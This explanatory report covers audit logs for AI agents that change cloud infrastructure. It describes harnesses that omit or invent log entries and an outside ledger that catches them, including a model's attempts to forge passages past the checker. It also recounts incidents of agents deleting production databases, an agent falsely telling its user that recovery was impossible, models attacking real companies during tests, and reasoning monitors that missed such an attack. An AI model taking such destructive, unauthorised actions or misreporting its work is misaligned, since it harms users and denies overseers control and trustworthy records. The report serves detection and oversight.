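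Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked the models directly whether each aider record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented sentences were easier to spot, and Claude caught all 14. The samples are small, but the results agree with the proof that a clean omission leaves no contradiction in the record, as an invented sentence can.

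The logs were still useful for diagnosis. The three models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But each model overstated the share of its quotations that were supported by something beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The retailer could reasonably use a model to explain the loss of volume 7 from the harness's log, but it shouldn't rely on the same model to confirm that the log is reliable.

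### An outside ledger

The remedy in *Hearsay* is to add a second log writer at the two points the harness has to use. One part copies everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Their combined records form a ledger that the harness can't write to.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Passages found only in the ledger were omitted from the record, while passages found only in the record were invented or changed. Each record format needs a short rule for splitting the file into passages and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

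| Test | False or altered records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records aider wrote falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs of the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the fairest test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. On those 84 clean records, the comparison also reported calls that SWE-agent itself had lost in 15 cases, which were real gaps. The DeepSeek runs show how much the comparison depends on its exemptions. When the researchers applied only the exemptions they had named in advance, nearly a third of the clean records raised an alarm, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never reaches that part of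 the ledger. A company that writes its own rules can expect a similar period of false alarms.

With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, even if the records were independent. They came from only three harnesses and fourteen tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the complete rules and asked it to write passages that the program would accept. New text failed in all 65 attempts, but a repeated copy of a genuine sentence passed in all 35, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. They changed the program so that each ledger entry could account for only one passage in the record, and the next 50 attempts all failed. But the stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

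A harness could also give the model and the record the same false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed test results to passes before either received them, so the copy of the model's traffic was false too. The other half of the ledger logged each test's exit code, the number with which a program signals success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The retailer therefore needs more than a faithful copy of the agent's conversation. If a tool falsely told the agent that volume 7 had a backup, the conversation would confirm that the agent had read this, but only the provider could confirm whether a backup existed.

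The ledger is also reliable only if its operator is honest, because whoever controls it could rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. They also blocked every network route out of the test environment except the one through the ledger. A company that lets its agents use the open internet couldn't be sure that all their traffic passed through the ledger.

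None of the tasks involved cloud infrastructure, so the detection rates don't predict how many missing deletions a comparison with CloudTrail would find. CloudTrail's entries have request numbers and fixed fields, which should make them easier to match than free text. But they arrive late and cover everyone who uses the account, whereas the ledger covered one short run at a time.

### Comparing the agent's log with the provider's

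The retailer can do its own two-way comparison without building a ledger, because the provider already keeps one of the two logs. Suppose that on one night in March the logs contain these deletions:

| Result | Harness's log | Provider's log | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Volumes 3 and 9 | Volumes 3 and 9 | Both systems handled the same calls | Check the approvals |
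| Missing from the harness's log | None | Volume 15 | Unlogged route, lost entry, or another user of the credential | Find out who held the credential |
| Extra in the harness's log | Volume 12 | None | Crash before sending, late or lost provider entry, or invented entry | Search again later and check whether volume 12 exists |
| Matched, but different | Volume 18, dry run on | Volume 18, dry run off | Harness logged a draft of the command, or somebody edited the entry | Compare with the gateway's log |

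Volume 15 is the most urgent case because it is gone and the harness has no record of why. Anyone who compared only the number of deletions or the volume names would miss the discrepancy in the last row, so the comparison has to include every argument that changes what a command does.

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a period that ended long enough ago for late entries to have arrived.
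2. Take from the provider's log every change made with any credential the agent could have used, including those it shares with people. Selecting only the entries already marked as the agent's would exclude the ones most likely to be missing from the harness's log.
3. Match entries by the provider's request number, which the harness should have saved with the response. Time and volume name are a weaker substitute.
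4. Use each provider entry only once. Otherwise a copied entry in the harness's log would pass, as the repeated sentences did in *Hearsay*.
5. Compare the arguments and outcomes of the matched pairs.
6. Explain everything left over in both directions, and write down what remains unexplained.

If the retailer uses the policy decision point's log instead of the harness's, permissions with no matching deletion will be common. In Shaw's tests, thousands of recorded permissions reached the client too late or never, so these entries are often harmless, but it is rarely harmless for a deletion to have no matching permission.

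The retailer can then check both logs against the volumes themselves:

`volumes at the start + created − deleted = volumes at the end`

If there were 212 volumes on 1 March and the provider's log shows 6 created and 9 deleted, 209 should remain on 31 March. If the inventory lists 208, at least one deletion is missing from both logs. This check doesn't catch a volume that somebody created and deleted within the month if neither log recorded it, but daily inventories would catch more of these cases.

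An outsider shouldn't rely on a spreadsheet the retailer exported, because the retailer could remove volume 15 from it. The outsider needs either direct read access to the provider's log or the original log files with the provider's signed digests. Zhao suggests that standards should require companies to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. If a company compares them only after an accident, the provider's entries may have expired.

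The system that should supply the second record depends on the action. If the agent drops a table inside the order database, the control plane never receives a request, so the comparison has to use the database's own audit log. A change to the retailer's internal approval rules may have no outside record until somebody arranges one.

### Measuring coverage

Comparing two logs can reveal only actions that at least one of them recorded. Companies usually rely on the supplier's description to learn which actions pass through a gateway, and that description may cover only the normal route.

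*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) describes a way to measure coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls, from none to enforcement in the operating system's kernel. The accompanying software predicts from a control's source code which paths the control can check. It then runs a fixed set of actions and compares the control's records with those of a sensor in the kernel. Each action counts as checked, bypassed or prevented.

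That is another two-way comparison with a second writer, but it tests the control instead of the agent. A supplier could publish the result, and a buyer could repeat the test. The published experiment matched the predictions, but its workload used only 4 of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are based on analysis of the designs.

Toyoda and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how much activity a control can cover and how much of it the control can interpret. A gateway receives the full arguments of each tool call that reaches it. Kernel records cover nearly everything the agent's programs do, but they omit the content of messages and include unrelated activity. A kernel record might show that a program contacted the cloud provider at 02:14, but not which volume it named. Neither the gateway nor the kernel would be a sufficient second writer for the retailer, but a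 kernel record could reveal a connection that the gateway had missed and prompt a search of the provider's log.

For the volumes themselves, the retailer is in a better position than these results might suggest, because a deletion has to reach the provider's control plane to have any effect, whatever route it takes through the agent's machine. Coverage there depends mainly on whether the provider logs that type of request. Connecting the log entry with the agent, the instruction and the approval is harder.

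### What to leave out of a claim

Logs cannot establish some facts even if every expected record exists and all of them agree. Zhao's examples include what an approver understood, who bears legal responsibility, and whether any action bypassed every recorded path.

It is also easy to overstate what a signature proves. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) pairs each kind of evidence with the claim it supports, and a signature supports only the claim that a particular key or identity signed the record. A signed entry therefore does not prove that the deletion went as described.

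A log can also leave it unclear whether an approved action took place. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of volumes 3, 7 and 9, but the log contains deletions of only 3 and 9. *Decision Records* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, observes that most audit software writes an entry only when something happens, so a permitted action that never takes place leaves no entry. The lack of an entry for volume 7 could therefore mean that the agent changed its mind, that the harness crashed, or that an entry is missing. The retailer can reduce the ambiguity by closing every approval with an entry marking it as used, withdrawn or expired. The provider's log and the inventory can then confirm that volume 7 still exists.

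*Record Sufficiency* (2026), which relies on Zhao's proof, recommends that a record of a decision state what it does not establish. For the March claim, the retailer could tell its customers, "For each volume that our agent deleted according to the cloud provider's March log, our approval log contains an earlier approval that names the volume and came from an engineer's account. We have not shown that the provider's log is complete, that the engineers understood what they approved, or that anyone outside the company can verify the approval log."

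## Incidents: what the records could and could not establish

The example of Volume 7 and its lost orders is invented, but AI agents have deleted real databases, and real logs have lost entries with no agent involved. Accounts of these incidents often mix two problems that need different remedies. A failure of permission occurs when an agent or a person can make a change they should not be able to make. A perfect log would record that change but not prevent it. A failure of record occurs when nobody can establish what happened because an entry is missing, blank or wrong, even though the change itself may have been proper.

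### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted the backups of the database's storage volume.

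According to Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026), the agent dealt with a credential mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used a token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this.

Railway received the request, so its records should show which token deleted which volume, and when. The agent's motive is much less certain. Techyes warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot. The agent wrote the explanation that Crane's title calls a "confession" after the event, so it deserves less weight than reasoning saved before the command ran.

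The reasonably clear causes are permission failures. The agent could access a token with very broad permissions, and deleting the data also deleted the backups. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards.

In a similar incident in July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds and runs software for customers, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who was trying it out. In a post that The Stack reproduces, Lemkin says this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a "planning-only" mode and automatic separation of development and production databases, according to Fortune (2025). Those remedies suggest that the freeze was only an instruction to the agent and that no software enforced it.

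The agent then gave Lemkin false information about the damage. In posts that LatestLY reprints, Lemkin says the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, though accounts of the recovery differ, and Fortune describes it as manual. Lemkin could find out whether the data was recoverable only by trying to restore it. A transcript would have preserved the agent's false statement, and someone who trusted that statement might have given up on a database that still existed.

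Recovery can also damage the evidence. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers the AI conversation as well as the database. Unless Replit keeps a separate copy, a customer who restores the data could lose the conversation that led to its deletion. An investigator should export the conversation before rolling back.

NDTV reports that Masad also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". He wrote this two days after Lemkin's posts, so the company apparently still had questions about a deletion on its own platform.

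### An outage with two explanations

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about nearly everything else about the incident.

The newspaper's account relies on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make some changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it brief and attributes it to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says these could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change.

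These explanations are more compatible than they sound. An overly powerful role explains why someone or something could delete the environment, and Kiro's decision would explain why it tried. Whether to call the result an AI error or a user error is a question about responsibility, which no log can answer. But logs could settle several narrower questions:

- Did Kiro issue the deletion command?
- Did a person approve that exact command?
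- Whose credential did it use, and what else did that credential allow?
- When did the service stop, and when did it return?

Amazon probably has most of the answers. It wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders have to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees and that of Amazon, which sells both the agent and the cloud service.

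The retailer can use AWS's log as an independent record because AWS has no part in the retailer's dispute with its customers. In the Kiro case, Amazon supplied the agent, employed its user and ran the control plane, so outsiders have no independent record to check Amazon's log against, however good that log may be.

*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack notes that it didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

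### Test runs that attacked real companies

The best-documented case from late 2026 comes from Anthropic's own safety tests. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

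In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk, and deleted records. Four runs attacked the same company.

The main record was a transcript of each run, including the model's written reasoning and tool calls, which is far more than PocketOS or Amazon has made public. Anthropic could use it to follow runs of 10 to 34 hours step by step. Researchers could also restart the model at a chosen point, change the evidence it saw and check whether it behaved differently. When they added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A control plane's log couldn't support this test because it doesn't contain what the model had read.

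Even so, Anthropic's first reading of the transcripts was wrong in an important respect. In July, it reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had often written in their reasoning. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" from the model's words alone. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

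Stated reasons can mislead automated reviewers too. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer of infrastructure changes could reduce this risk by judging the commands and their results before reading the agent's explanation.

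The transcripts were also hard to search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 of them with an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The runs included the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

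The delay affects how long a company needs to keep its logs. CloudTrail's default history would have dropped a January event by May. The EU's six-month minimum, had it applied, would also have let a company delete the record before anyone knew to look for it. Anthropic could investigate the fourth incident only because it still had the transcripts.

### A record that nobody read

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip was written as if by a person who had seen someone near the scene, and the model made it up while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

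Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms the 7 October date. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The model's permissions were partly at fault. Anthropic's instructions banned several actions, including logging in, buying things and giving out personal data, but they didn't forbid the model to submit forms. A short list of forbidden actions will often omit one that matters. A rule that blocked every submission except those on an approved list would have prevented this tip, even though nobody had thought of murder inquiries.

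No record was missing, however. Anthropic could quote the text of the tip. The police had received it too, but their system flagged it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Both organisations had evidence of the same action, but for ten weeks neither knew what it was. Comparing the two records would have revealed little, because they agreed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other minor cases, in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects and considers them much less serious than the break-ins. The tip did no known harm, but only because the spam filter caught it.

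A long delay would be worse for infrastructure, because a deleted backup or a new administrator account can do more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Nobody can read every entry from a busy agent, but the retailer could send rare and serious changes, such as deletions, new permissions and changes to logging, to a named person within minutes. For the rest, a nightly comparison with the provider's log and a small random sample might be enough. Few people would have written a filter for false murder tips, so the random sample is important for finding kinds of trouble that the filter's author didn't expect.

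### Seventeen days of incomplete security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the logs that its cloud customers use to spot intruders. No AI agent was involved. The company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, traces the loss to a fix for a bug in the log collection service. Deploying that fix triggered another bug in the internal programs that upload log data, and some of those programs malfunctioned.

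The problem that caused Microsoft to lose security logs began on 2 September. Microsoft detected it on 5 September and began periodically restarting the affected programs or servers, which made the logs more complete but could delay them, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Microsoft's notice to customers gives 19 September as the end of the affected period, according to Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*. The gaps affected Entra, which manages identities and sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks.

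The customers' services kept running for the 17 days, so in effect these systems failed open. Microsoft could explain why the entries were missing, but not what all of them would have contained. It said that the fault was unrelated to a security compromise, but this only describes the cause of the loss. An intruder could still have used a customer's account in the meantime, and a customer with no other record of sign-ins couldn't rule that out.

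It's also unclear whether every customer that lost logs knows it. Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost logs and hadn't heard from the company. A customer that wasn't told may assume nothing happened during the two weeks when entries are missing.

### Blank entries and unrecorded settings

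Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's documents, and the audit log should identify each file it reads. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a problem noticed on 4 July 2025, when Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without a matching log entry. A user could cause this deliberately by phrasing the request in a certain way.

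Accounts differ on what was missing from the Copilot log. Pistachio's post describes access that didn't appear in the log, but Heise's *AI assistant* says that Copilot wrote an empty entry. Tony Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, also describes file data missing from the records. If Heise and Redmond are right, comparing the number of requests with the number of log entries would not have revealed the problem. The same is true of PayPal's blank columns. An investigator searching the Copilot log for everyone who had read a stolen file would have missed those who read it through Copilot.

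Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August and rated it "important", but reportedly chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. The fix made new records complete, but customers who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to distrust their earlier records.

A fault in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, is closer to the retailer's problem because the missing records were of changes rather than of documents being read. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that the tool didn't log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to how agents were shared, how users authenticated, what the agents logged and whether they were published.

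This gap is among the most serious possible because someone could have changed an agent's logging settings without leaving an entry, and an investigator might then have found later records missing with no explanation. The missing entries were also the platform's own, the kind the retailer would use to check its harness. A second writer makes a gap more likely to be noticed, but it needs tests too. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but anyone with an account could have done the basic check by changing a setting and looking for the entry.

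### Would stopping have helped?

The table separates the failures and asks what would have happened if each system had refused to act whenever its log reported an error.

| Case | Main failure | Likely effect of the halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Permission: broad token, backups deleted with the data | None, unless a log had failed first |
| Replit | Permission: agent could alter production during a freeze | None, unless a log had failed first |
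| Kiro | Permission, by Amazon's account | Unknown |
| Anthropic's security tests | Permission: open connection, unclear scope | None, since the transcripts existed |
| False police tip | Permission, then ten weeks without review | None, since the records existed |
| Microsoft's security logs | Record: uploads malfunctioned | Could have blocked actions, at great cost |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Record: file details missing | None without a check of the contents |
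| Copilot Studio | Record: no entries for some changes | None without a check for the entry |

These cases give the halt rule surprisingly little direct support. No log is known to have failed just before one of the agents did its damage. In the two Copilot cases, the software apparently continued as if logging had worked, so a rule triggered by an error would not have taken effect.

A stricter rule might have helped PocketOS if it had required a durable intent record with an approval for that exact volume and the location of its backups. The harness would have found no such approval, and the recorded location might have revealed that the backups would be deleted too. But the rule would block the deletion because approval was missing, even if the log was working perfectly. It would also need to cover every route to Railway, including direct use of a stray token.

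The Microsoft loss is the strongest argument against a broad halt. If Entra had refused every sign-in it couldn't fully log, customers might have been locked out of their own systems for much of those 17 days. A narrower rule could have allowed sign-ins but blocked new administrator accounts. That rule would still have had to require confirmation from the central log, because the known fault was in the upload and a server that confirmed only the write to its own disk might not have detected it.

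*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's response to the break-ins, a rough example of what a deliberate stop can interrupt. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company temporarily paused some training, outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that in October the company cut its evaluations off from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents.

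The October measure resembles NIST's degraded mode because testing can continue without the part that could harm outsiders, but a model that will later work on the live web may behave differently when tested without it. The comparison with logging is loose because people ordered these pauses after finding harmful actions, whereas a halt rule would act automatically when a log write failed.

A system that halts when it cannot write its audit log, as Vault can, may also take down a service that people depend on. Customers may learn only that the service was down. The outage could easily enter the public record as a storage fault, which makes the harm from halting harder to see than the harm from a deleted database.

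### What case reports leave out

Incidents become public because they did damage, embarrassed a large company or made a good story, while routine changes that agents make correctly go unreported. The retailer therefore can't use public incidents to estimate how often agents make harmful changes. The search of 481 million transcripts comes closer to a proper count, but it covered Anthropic's tests and training, where many runs had no internet access, and was limited to serious cases, so dividing four by 481 million would not give the risk of letting an agent manage cloud storage.

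Nearly everyone who described these incidents had something at stake. Crane had customers to answer to and blames Cursor, Railway and the AI industry. Amazon sells Kiro, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. Their accounts may still be true, and statements against a party's own interest deserve more weight. Anthropic, for instance, withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better. It also gave METR access to the transcripts and to its staff so that METR could independently test the new explanation.

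Incidents that nobody notices are the hardest to learn from. People noticed the missing databases because customers needed them, and Knowles found the Copilot Studio gap because she looked for particular entries. If an agent widened a firewall rule through a tool that failed to log the change, the incident might never appear in any catalogue. Catalogues therefore probably undercount logging failures more than permission failures, because a missing log entry is harder to notice than a deleted database.

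The retailer could get better evidence from its own systems. Once a month, it could pick 50 changes at random from its inventory of volumes, permissions and network rules, including ones that caused no trouble. Someone outside the storage team would then try to work out who or what made each change, on whose authority and why. If that person could explain only 41, the retailer would have nine gaps to investigate before any of them led to an incident.
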